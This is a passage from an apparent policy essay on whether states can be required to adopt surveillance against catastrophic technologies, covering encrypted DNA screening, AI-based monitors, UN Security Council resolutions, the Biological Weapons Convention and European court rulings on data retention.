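3. The servers together hold a secret key, k, that none of them has alone. They raise the disguised number to that power and return H(x)^(rk).
4. The supplier's computer removes r, leaving H(x)^k. A database holds the same kind of number for every known hazard, made with the same key, so a match reveals a dangerous piece.

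The screening relies on arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but reversing the operation would take any known computer far too long. If cryptographers are right that reversing it is this hard, it can be proved that the servers learn nothing about the order and that the supplier cannot read the list of hazards. People also have to trust the server operators not to pool their shares of the key. The proof does not show that the list is complete, that the supplier sent every order through the system, or that anyone acted on a match. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* reports that cryptography can bring central screening even to machines with no network connection, but an owner who can open the machine and bypass the lock can defeat the screening.

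Most refusing states would find encrypted screening easy to accept, because it would reveal nothing about lawful orders to foreign officials and would not require monitoring ordinary citizens' homes. It works because it only has to check whether an ordered sequence matches a known hazard. No comparable test exists for whether someone at home is planning an attack.

An AI monitor could examine video or conversations on a sealed computer and report only whether it had found a serious danger. The operator would then wipe everything it had seen from its memory. No human would watch unless the monitor reported a danger. If it could send only one yes or no each day, its reports on one person over a year would contain 365 bits, about as much information as 46 characters of text.

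Limiting the length of the answer does restrict what a government can learn, but the choice of question matters more, because one bit is enough to reveal whether someone belongs to the opposition. Outsiders would therefore need to know which program was running. Special processors can help by signing a digital fingerprint of the software they have loaded. If the chip is sound and its maker honest, the signature shows that the approved program ran, but not that the program judges people well. Nor can anyone prove that wiping the computer's memory removed every copy of the data, because ordinary data can be copied without a trace, and the camera might have sent the same video somewhere else before the sealed computer received it. Citizens would have to rely on hardware inspections by people with no reason to hide a problem.

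Designs like these might one day meet Nielsen's aim of "provably beneficial surveillance." It would guarantee many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology, though he thinks no real-world system could be mathematically proven as a whole. Besides outside oversight, he would consider competition and dividing the work among people with different motives, both of which past systems often lacked.

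Nielsen finds it partly encouraging that large technology companies and the US National Security Agency appear to have done surprisingly little harm with the data they hold, even though Apple, for example, knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worldwide monitoring system would have police behind it and no competitor, whereas Apple cannot arrest anyone and its customers can leave. Nielsen does not offer these organisations as a model, but asks why they have done less harm than the Stasi.

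For now, the narrowest kinds of monitoring offer the strongest guarantees. A state could accept encrypted DNA screening after its own cryptographers checked the method. If other states asked it to accept cameras in every home, its experts could examine the chips and software, but they would have to trust the people who controlled them, including whoever was in control twenty years later.

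## Whether international bodies can bind every state

International law consists mostly of rules that states have agreed to follow, so even a government with no objection to encrypted DNA screening usually has no legal duty to adopt it. To bind every state, a monitoring requirement would need either a treaty that all of them joined or an order from the United Nations Security Council. Any state can stay out of a treaty, whereas only the Council's five permanent members can veto an order. Those five include China and the United States, which together have more than half of the companies that make gene-length DNA.

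### Treaties and the Security Council

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and a state that accepts one can usually leave. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention can withdraw on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb less than four years later. It can also take a long time for every state to join a treaty. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but the last UN members did not join until 2009.

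The Security Council can act within days. Its power comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, and from two more general articles:

1. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists.
2. Under Article 41, it chooses measures short of force. The article mentions cutting trade and communications, but only as examples.
3. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions.
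4. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other treaty.

The UN's 193 member states accepted the Charter's rules when they joined. A state that defies a Chapter VII resolution is therefore breaking a commitment, and its legal position is much weaker than that of a state that never signed a monitoring treaty. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Under international law, a government cannot use its constitution as an excuse for not complying, although its own courts may refuse to apply the measure.

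A Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the fifteen members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. About a quarter of the world's people live in those five countries. The Council could impose monitoring on a small democracy that objected, but the United States could veto a resolution that conflicted with its constitutional rules on searches. The five can also use their vetoes to protect their allies.

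A Security Council resolution with no end date stays in force until the Council repeals it, and any permanent member can veto the repeal. A democracy that accepted surveillance in an emergency could therefore remain legally committed to it long after the danger had passed. An expiry date would prevent this, but any permanent member could then end the requirement by vetoing its renewal.

### The duty not to harm other countries

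States also have duties under customary law, the rules they have come to treat as binding through general practice. One is a duty not to let their territory become a source of serious harm to other countries. This duty is usually traced to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may permit its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter even though a private company owned it.

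The tribunal also made the smelter measure its emissions and the local weather, and limit its output accordingly. International bodies have therefore been ordering monitoring to protect neighbours since 1941. But this order covered a single plant that had already done damage, and Canada had agreed beforehand to accept the ruling.

In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. Nobody could prove who had laid them, but in the Corfu Channel case in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible. The Court found that Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had not warned the ships. The Court based its ruling on a state's duty not to "knowingly" allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. If the duty covers only what governments know, a state that refused surveillance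 would be harder to blame than one that watched everybody, which would give governments a reason not to look.

Courts have since made it harder for states to plead ignorance by developing the standard of due diligence, the care reasonably expected of a state. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court held that due diligence includes monitoring private operators. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had drafted articles that cover even activities with a low probability of causing a disaster abroad, a description that fits laboratory work with dangerous viruses.

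The standard of diligence can also rise as scientific knowledge grows, as the seabed chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal observed in 2011. The licensing democracy's legal duty, like its moral duty, could therefore come to require more than its licences do.

These rulings provide good support for a duty to license dangerous laboratories, and perhaps to screen DNA orders. They don't readily extend to a duty to watch the whole population, because the operators in the pollution cases ran known facilities with known hazards, whereas almost everyone under blanket surveillance would be harmless. Due diligence also requires reasonable effort rather than success, so a state could meet it and still fall far short of the 99.99988 per cent reliability that an easy technology would require. And in the 2007 case the Court said that states must stay within international law when they prevent harm, so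 they can't ignore human rights.

Enforcement of the duty is also weak. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Compliance can also be slow, and Albania did not settle what it owed Britain until the 1990s. A judgment would do little good if it came after a pandemic had killed billions of people.

### Resolution 1540

For most of its history, the Security Council used Chapter VII against particular governments or armed groups in particular crises. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The resolution had no end date. Several of the financial duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by then, but the Council made them binding on all states.

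The closest precedent for a monitoring requirement followed on 28 April 2004. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), the Council applied the same method to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, and diplomats were worried about private sellers and buyers. Two months earlier, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. The resolution has three main obligations:

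1. States must not support non-state actors who try to develop, acquire or use these weapons.
2. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, possess or use them, or to attempt, assist or finance any of this.
3. They must establish domestic controls, which means keeping track of weapons and related materials, guarding them physically, policing borders against smuggling, and controlling exports.

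UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as any "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority, which includes the lone attacker Bostrom worries about. Since 2004, it has required every state to ban such actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

How much a state must do beyond passing a law is less clear. States must adopt the prohibitions "in accordance with their national procedures", so a parliament can debate them and choose their wording, but it must adopt some. The laws and controls must also be "appropriate" and "effective". A government can defend its measures as appropriate to its circumstances even when critics say they don't work, and the Council named no one to settle such disagreements. The licensing democracy could make a strong case today that its laboratory rules meet both requirements.

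The definition of "related materials" is another limit. It covers only materials, equipment and technology that appear in relevant treaties and arrangements or on a state's own control list. A household ingredient would fall outside it, and a general-purpose AI model probably would too, unless a government lists it.

### Pakistan's objection

Pakistan was an elected member of the Security Council when the five permanent members circulated their draft. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, objected that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". The UN Charter lets a small body act in emergencies but leaves general lawmaking to treaties, which states are free to reject. Pakistan also considered the Council a poor judge of proliferation, because its five permanent members all had nuclear weapons and a veto. India, which was not on the Council, had similar complaints.

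In response, the sponsors removed an explicit reference to intercepting shipments, which China opposed, and added a paragraph stating that the resolution does not alter states' rights and duties under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. They also gave assurances that the resolution did not authorise force. Pakistan then voted in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously.

They also argued that a treaty would take years to negotiate while terrorists were already looking for weapons. This explains why the Council acted first, but not why its rules should be permanent, because states could have negotiated a treaty to replace them. The legal reply is stronger, because Article 39 mentions any threat to the peace, and neither it nor Article 41 limits the Council to a single country or crisis.

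States' later conduct also weakens Pakistan's objection. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, and the Council has repeatedly renewed the mandate of the committee that oversees Resolution 1540, most recently until 2032. The objection has largely failed as a legal claim about the Council's powers, but it still has force as a claim about fairness. States accepted the resolution partly because it required measures most of them already favoured and left the details to them, and neither would be true of continuous surveillance.

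Most states have reported on their measures, but a report does not show that a state's controls work. States had six months to submit a first report. About two-thirds had done so by the spring of 2006, and 185 of the 193 members had by the committee's last comprehensive review, in 2022. The committee compares each state's laws and measures with a table of more than 300 entries, using the state's reports and public information. It has no inspectors, and it describes the table as an aid to implementation, not a test of compliance.

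The regulation of DNA synthesis suggests that the resolution has required little in practice. The United Kingdom and China both voted for "appropriate effective" controls more than twenty years ago, but the United Kingdom relies on voluntary screening guidance and China has no national rule. The Council has not treated either country as in breach.

### From requiring laws to requiring surveillance

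The Council has already ordered some surveillance. In Resolution 2396 (2017), which concerned people returning from fighting for the Islamic State, it required all states to develop the ability to collect and analyse airline passenger records. They must also build systems that collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and photographs, to identify terrorists. The vote was again unanimous. These binding duties go well beyond passing a law, because they require states to gather information about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

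A resolution on technology that lets one person cause mass casualties could use the same wording. In 2014 the Security Council treated a natural epidemic, Ebola in West Africa, as a "threat to the peace". A technology that let one person start a pandemic would surely qualify too.

Even so, passenger records are a modest example, because airlines already collected them for their own purposes and they cover only people who fly. The Council also told states to respect human rights when using the records and to follow domestic law when collecting biometric data. Years later, many states still had no working system for passenger records. A resolution requiring cameras in homes would demand far more of governments, and if it kept a reference to domestic law, it might not oblige the licensing democracy to install any.

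Compliance would also be much harder to check. A committee can confirm that a law exists by reading it, but could not easily confirm that a state met a requirement to stop 99.9 per cent of attackers. Bostrom guesses that a country of 10 million people would have about ten attackers in fifty years. A country with only a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one would still have a 35 per cent chance of stopping all ten, so a perfect record would not prove compliance. The Council would have to specify equipment and staff instead of results, or send testers to imitate attackers, as the American government plans to do with disguised DNA orders. Either would mean letting outsiders examine a country's domestic security system, which many governments that favour surveillance would resist as strongly as those that oppose it.

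This problem is much smaller at chokepoints such as DNA synthesis companies. Testers can place a hundred disguised orders with these companies in a week without learning anything about their other customers. A Security Council resolution requiring screening could build on the controls in Resolution 1540, and compliance would be fairly easy to check without intruding on privacy at home. The remaining obstacle would be that any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it.

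### The Biological Weapons Convention

The main treaty on biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for checking compliance. It came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production, acquisition and stockpiling of these weapons. It had 188 parties in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025). Each party must prevent these activities on its own territory, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Parties therefore had a duty to stop private makers of biological weapons long before Resolution 1540, but the Convention leaves each government to judge its own compliance.

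The Soviet Union helped to draft the Convention, then abused this trust by secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. A party that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto. Russia did this in 2022 with allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it, and the other three permanent members voted against.

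Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories and to accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but might learn the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Because the talks required consensus, the refusal ended them even for European governments that wanted to go ahead.

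This is the nearest real case to Bostrom's refusing state, although the American objections were about security and trade secrets, not citizens' privacy. The objection that inspections would not work has held up best. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon. Lewis recalls that earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries. Judging a site from a distance is no more reliable. Lewis cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to implicate it. He says the plant was suspected of making biological weapons, but the suspicion was of chemical weapons.

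Verification of this kind would also do little to stop lone attackers. The protocol's inspectors would have visited declared facilities to look for government weapons programmes, so they would not have searched the rented rooms where one person might work. National licences and DNA screening matter more against lone attackers, and a government could adopt both while refusing all foreign inspectors.

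### President Trump's proposal for AI verification

The American position appeared to change on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Because the United States had resisted binding verification for decades, Fluegel saw a political opening and urged other states to act quickly. He did not expect AI alone to solve the technical problem.

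The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account by a specialist who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the proposal took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The government published no plan and submitted no paper on the idea to the talks in Geneva that December. It did hold a lunchtime event there, at which Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses of AI, including helping states fill in their voluntary reports, flagging worrying research, watching supply chains and improving DNA screening. He said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end.

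His list is arguably more useful against a lone attacker than a verification system would be. Better screening and closer attention to supply chains could stop a private person from getting the materials for a weapon, and neither requires a new treaty. But these are national measures, so a state can decline to adopt them.

### The talks in Geneva

Since 2022, a working group of member states has been discussing how to strengthen the Convention, with verification as one of seven topics. The group also works by consensus. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports on the August session, most delegations supported the direction of the draft report, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification, which suggests its position had changed less than the president's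 speech implied.

By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, including parts settled only informally. But agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if states do not accept the whole report, and some delegates had already gone back on wording they had approved in private. Delegates had still not settled the hardest subjects, such as export restrictions and whether the new bodies would themselves need consensus to act. The Italian ambassador, who had presided over the conference that created the group, warned that the whole process risked "imploding" if the last session failed.

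That session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres said the Convention still lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any means of verifying compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The draft would create the first two (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*), but it offers only a path towards further work on verification.

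The Trench describes an earlier draft that would have set up another working group to develop compliance measures, possibly including binding ones. So even if the session succeeds, states will have agreed only to discuss verification. Any recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. The next is in 2032, so the chair wanted some decisions to take effect at the 2027 conference. A process with five-year intervals would be too slow to deal with a technology that appeared with as little warning as Bostrom fears.

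### Diplomacy on AI

There is even less binding law on AI. In the same week as Trump's proposal, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected international control of AI. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes him contrasting "bureaucratic management" with "the independence and sovereignty of nations". The United States was therefore offering AI to help enforce a treaty on biology while refusing any comparable international authority over AI. The two positions are consistent if American officials regard AI as a tool they would supply and control, but other governments have little reason to trust a verification system on those terms.

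China prefers to work through the UN. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) recommend a UN-centred system and list what exists so far. The General Assembly has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can compare policies. Neither can bind states, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would presumably bind only the states that joined it, and only as far as its founding treaty allowed.

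The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, and at a summit in Washington that September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American and Chinese statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither mentions limits on what companies may build or release. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

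An incident channel could still help against misuse. If an AI company in one country discovered that someone had used its model to plan a biological attack in the other, a fast warning might save many lives, and neither government would have to monitor anyone new. But a channel can only pass on what somebody has noticed, so it does nothing about a user whose country has no checks, or about an open-weight model running on a private computer.

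Lewis, writing a few weeks before the summit, argued that the parties to a real agreement must see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that it requires action. The leaders of the major nuclear powers, including China's, must personally support the agreement. He would not begin at the UN, because each extra participant makes agreement harder. He doubted that China and Russia were willing to discuss the risks seriously, and he warned that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress. The summit weakens his doubt about China a little, since the two governments have at least agreed to exchange views on the risks.

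His advice to keep the group small seems to conflict with Bostrom's argument, which implies that even one state outside the system may be too many. Resolution 1540 suggests a way to reconcile them. The five permanent members first negotiated a text among themselves, and the Council then made it binding on everyone. The same could happen with AI or DNA screening if Washington and Beijing agreed on a standard that the other three permanent members could accept. Smaller states would have the same complaint that Pakistan had in 2004, with more reason if the standard included surveillance.

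On AI, even bilateral cooperation between the United States and China has barely started. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the next talks had yet to take place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

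## How courts treat surveillance ordered from outside the state

Courts may stop a government from obeying an outside order to watch its population. Courts in Europe and the United States have ruled on several such conflicts, in which the pressure came from the European Union, the UN Security Council or an agreement with another country. None of the cases involved a technology that could kill millions of people, but the rulings are the best guide to how much surveillance a court would accept and what evidence of danger it would require.

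### The human rights test

Most states with no constitutional right to privacy have still promised by treaty to respect it. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence (Naidu, *The Right to Privacy and Mass Surveillance*). The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the covenant, treats an interference as arbitrary unless it is necessary for and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar test.

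Preventing billions of deaths is plainly a legitimate aim, so a dispute about the licensing democracy would be about necessity and proportionality. The covenant forbids cameras in homes if licences and DNA screening would be enough to prevent those deaths. If they would not be enough, a judge would have to weigh the intrusion against the size and probability of the danger.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights said in 2018 that surveillance must be based on publicly accessible law, which should specify whom the authorities may watch and for how long, and that secret rules do not count as law. This could be difficult for a government that cannot explain a danger without teaching people how to cause it, but the government could publish the rules and show judges the technical evidence in private.

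Article 4 of the covenant lets a state suspend some rights, including privacy, in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government has to proclaim the emergency, notify the other parties and go no further than the situation strictly requires. The Human Rights Committee holds that such measures must be temporary. But Article 4 does not oblige a government to suspend privacy, so other states could not use it to compel a government that preferred not to.

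The European Court of Human Rights gives states more leeway under a nearly identical clause in the European Convention. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain declared an emergency and detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2009 the court accepted that there had been an emergency, even though al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain. It reasoned that a state does not have to wait for a disaster before acting, and said that its case law had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. Britain still lost because the policy applied only to foreigners, which was unjustified discrimination.

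### The Data Retention Directive

The EU has already tried to make reluctant states monitor their populations. In 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London, it adopted the Data Retention Directive, which each member state had to carry out through its own legislation. The directive made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications so that the police could use them to investigate serious crime. According to Agence Europe's *Most member states want new EU legislative framework*, the records covered the source, destination, time, duration and type of each communication, the equipment, and the location of mobile phones, and companies had to keep them for between six months and two years. The records did not include what people said or wrote.

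Governments adopted the directive by majority vote, although Ireland and Slovakia voted against it. Ireland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul it, arguing that the EU had passed a policing measure under its rules for the common market. Policing measures needed unanimity at the time, so Ireland could have vetoed one. The CJEU ruled against Ireland in 2009, and the directive bound even the states that had voted against it, much as a Chapter VII resolution would.

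National courts then began to strike down the laws that implemented the Data Retention Directive. Romania's Constitutional Court did so on 8 October 2009. Its main objection was that retention covers everybody, whether or not they are under investigation, and so is "likely to overturn the presumption of innocence" (quoted in Digital Rights Ireland, *English translation of Romanian data retention decision now available*). The court also refused to accept unspecified threats to national security as a justification (Jones, *National legal challenges to the Data Retention Directive*).

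In Germany, 35,000 people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which annulled the German law on 2 March 2010. The judges found that the law did too little to keep the data secure, restrict their use and give people a remedy. But they held that Germany could carry out the directive constitutionally (Kaiser 2010, *German Federal Constitutional Court*). The Czech Constitutional Court made a similar ruling on 22 March 2011 (Molek 2012, *Czech Constitutional Court*). The Czech judges objected that the national law kept data for longer than the directive required and did not restrict their use to serious crime, but they did not object in principle to a better version.

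Only the Romanian court objected to recording everybody. The Czech government amended its law. Germany could have done the same, and its Interior Ministry wanted to, but the Justice Ministry proposed a "quick freeze" instead. Companies would preserve records they already held when the police or a prosecutor asked, and a judge would decide whether investigators could see them. Germany's continued refusal was therefore a political choice, though it began with a constitutional ruling. If another government said its constitution prevented it from monitoring people, other states would need to determine whether the obstacle was constitutional or political.

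The European Commission, which enforces EU law, did not accept a quick freeze as a substitute. Its internal note *Infringement proceedings against Germany* (2012) describes a very serious infringement by a state that "deliberately refuses" to comply, which is close to Bostrom's idea of a delinquent state. DW's *EU sues Germany over data* (2012) reports that the Commission demanded more than €315,000 a day, or about €115 million a year.

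Romania gave in, and its Chamber of Deputies passed a new law in May 2012 by 197 votes to 18. Jones reports that concerns about fundamental rights hardly came up in the chamber, and that critics thought the law's only purpose was to avoid EU penalties. The Constitutional Court struck down the new law too, in July 2014.

### Sweden's fine

Sweden missed the September 2007 deadline without a constitutional ruling to cite as a reason, and the CJEU found it in breach in February 2010. In March 2011 a sixth of its members of parliament used a special constitutional procedure to postpone the bill for a year, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber), 30 May 2013* (2013). The law took effect in May 2012.

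The Commission still wanted a penalty. Sweden replied that it had faced an extensive political debate and a difficult choice between privacy and fighting crime. The CJEU rejected this defence because no member state may use its internal laws, practices or difficulties to justify a breach of EU law. The court gave Sweden some credit for having obeyed all earlier judgments of this kind and ordered it to pay €3 million (CJEU, *Sweden is ordered to make a lump sum payment*, 2013). That was about 31 cents per Swede for a delay of more than four and a half years. Sweden paid on 19 August 2013.

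Less than eight months later, on 8 April 2014, the CJEU annulled the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland*. It found that the directive caused a "particularly serious interference" with privacy and data protection and did not limit that interference to what was strictly necessary, according to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014). The directive covered people with no connection to any crime and set no precise limits on who could see their data. SCL's *Data Retention Directive Declared Invalid* (2014) notes that the annulment ran from the day the directive came into force. Sweden had therefore paid a fine for its delay in implementing a directive that was never legally valid.

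The Swedish telephone company Tele2 stopped storing the data within days. The authorities ordered it to resume, and the dispute reached the CJEU. In December 2016 the court held that EU law does not let a state make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. Sweden's law therefore breached EU law, less than four years after Sweden was fined for not having a law of that kind.

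This history supports the refusing state less than it seems to. EU law treats a directive as valid until the CJEU annuls it, and states that dislike one can challenge it there, as Ireland did. If every government could ignore the rules it expected to defeat in court, the rules would have little force. But this argument depends on having a court to go to, and a state that thinks a Security Council resolution violates human rights cannot ask any court to annul it.

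The directive's supporters never had good evidence that it worked. At the hearing before the annulment, the British government admitted that it had no "scientific data" to show that retention was necessary. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) describes what it calls the first academic study of the directive's effect on crime, which covered 11 countries from 2000 to 2019. Crime fell significantly, starting at least a year after retention began, apparently because people felt watched rather than because the police made more arrests. Such an effect would do little to prevent mass killing, because the apocalyptic residual is so hard to deter.

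Judges have not insisted on statistics, however. In a 2024 case against Slovenia, the European Court of Human Rights said it had "no doubt" that tracing telephone traffic could be very important for law enforcement, although nobody had shown this with data. A government defending a monitoring requirement might therefore not have to prove how many attacks the requirement would prevent, but it would have more trouble justifying the number of innocent people covered.

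### The exception for threats to national security

The CJEU relaxed its position on 6 October 2020, in a case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. It ruled that a state may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data if the state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, though the government can renew it if the threat continues. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

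The ruling also allows software to search all of this data for signs of a threat, which is probably the closest European law comes to the automatic analysis in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. The conditions are strict. The search must have a time limit, the authorities must publish general information about it, and a person must check every match. The search criteria must be specific, reliable and set in advance, which excludes systems that revise their own criteria as they learn. A court reviews the decision to use the system.

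An exception meant for emergencies can last for decades. The French authorities have continuously declared since 1994 that a threat to national security exists, and France's highest courts have accepted this. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the scholar L. M. Landerer, who says France is "creatively exploiting" the exception. Berthélémy and Lund, who write for digital rights groups, say in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (2026) that data retention for national security has become permanent in practice in Denmark too.

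Targeted retention, the alternative that the CJEU suggested for ordinary serious crime, has not worked well either. A state can limit it to certain places or people, but Berthélémy and Lund say the areas Belgium chose cover almost the whole country. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that all 15 governments that answered a 2025 survey thought targeted retention was insufficient.

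The EU still has no common regime for data retention. Austria and Slovenia have no general duty to retain data, while Italy in effect keeps some for six years. Most governments want a new EU law, but the Commission had not proposed one by July 2026, and at least one influential state had reservations. In Germany, which once faced a daily fine for refusing, a government bill would make internet providers store IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection, for three months. The bill was still before parliament in mid-November, when Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged members to reject it.

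The CJEU may soon change the rules again. In 2024 it allowed France to store everyone's IP addresses, even to pursue copyright infringement, provided that their separation from other data is "watertight". In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges, proposed extending this reasoning to all traffic and location data. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) explains that, under his proposal, general retention would be lawful for purposes such as fighting crime if technical arrangements prevented anyone from combining the data into a picture of a person's private life. His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

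Berthélémy and Lund think he is weakening privacy standards to suit governments that refused to apply them. They point out that the CJEU has always treated storing data as an interference in itself, whether or not anyone looks at the data. But if the court agrees with him, a state could win approval for broader monitoring by designing it to reveal less, rather than by proving a greater threat. Encrypted DNA screening would benefit from this rule, but a camera in someone's home would be much harder to separate from the details of their life.

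### Passenger records

Airline records are a more direct test, because the Security Council itself ordered states to collect them, in Resolution 2396 of December 2017. In July of that year, the CJEU had already given an opinion on a draft agreement to send EU passengers' records to Canada. The court accepted that Canada could receive and automatically check the records of everyone who flew there. But Canada wanted to keep the records for five years, and the court held that once passengers had left the country, Canada could keep only the records of those who gave some objective reason for concern. The EU could not conclude the agreement in that form.

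A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the EU's directive on passenger records. In 2022 the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it so narrowly that many governments had to change their practice. States can keep every passenger's record for six months, and can keep a record longer only if there is objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk. They may collect records from all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise they must select particular routes or airports. The judges also barred the use of self-learning systems to analyse the records, as they had with telephone data.

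The judges also looked at false alarms. In 2018 and 2019, officials who reviewed the automatic matches found that at least five out of every six people flagged were of no interest. The judges did not reject the system for this, partly because a person has to review each match before the authorities act on it. The system in the earlier calculation flags about 100 innocent people for every attacker, which is a much worse ratio, so a court would probably care even more about what happens to people between the alarm and the review.

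The CJEU could limit the use of passenger records without defying the Security Council because Resolution 2396 requires states to respect human rights and does not set how long they must keep the records. If the resolution had required every state to keep all records for five years, the court could not have imposed the same limits without defying the Council.

### When a court and the Security Council disagree

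One such conflict involved Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put him on a list of people suspected of supporting al-Qaeda, and every state had to freeze his assets. The EU did so by regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. In 2005 a lower EU court held that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision.

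In 2008 the CJEU disagreed. It held that an international agreement, even the UN Charter, cannot override the fundamental rights in the EU's own constitutional order, and it annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi. It had no power to annul the Security Council's decision, and it left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU put Kadi back on its list, he won again, and the UN removed him from its own list in 2012.

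Kadi's case is hard to reconcile with Sweden's. The CJEU would not let Sweden use its internal law as an excuse against the EU, but it relied on the EU's own internal law against the UN. Courts in each legal order tend to treat that order's constitution as supreme, so a government caught between two conflicting orders has to break the law of one of them. If it obeys the court, it breaches the UN Charter, but the Charter gives other states no way to make the judges reverse their decision.

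The European Court of Human Rights has tried to avoid such conflicts. In 2011, in a case about a man detained by British forces in Iraq, it said it would presume that the Security Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless a resolution clearly says so. Under that presumption, a resolution that required only "effective" monitoring would not justify cameras in homes. The Council would have to explicitly require them, and a permanent member might find that harder to vote for.

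The *Kadi* judgment was one of the main reasons the Security Council created an ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. Governments designing a monitoring requirement could learn from this and include an independent review from the start, instead of waiting for a court to strike down the laws that implement the requirement.

### American courts

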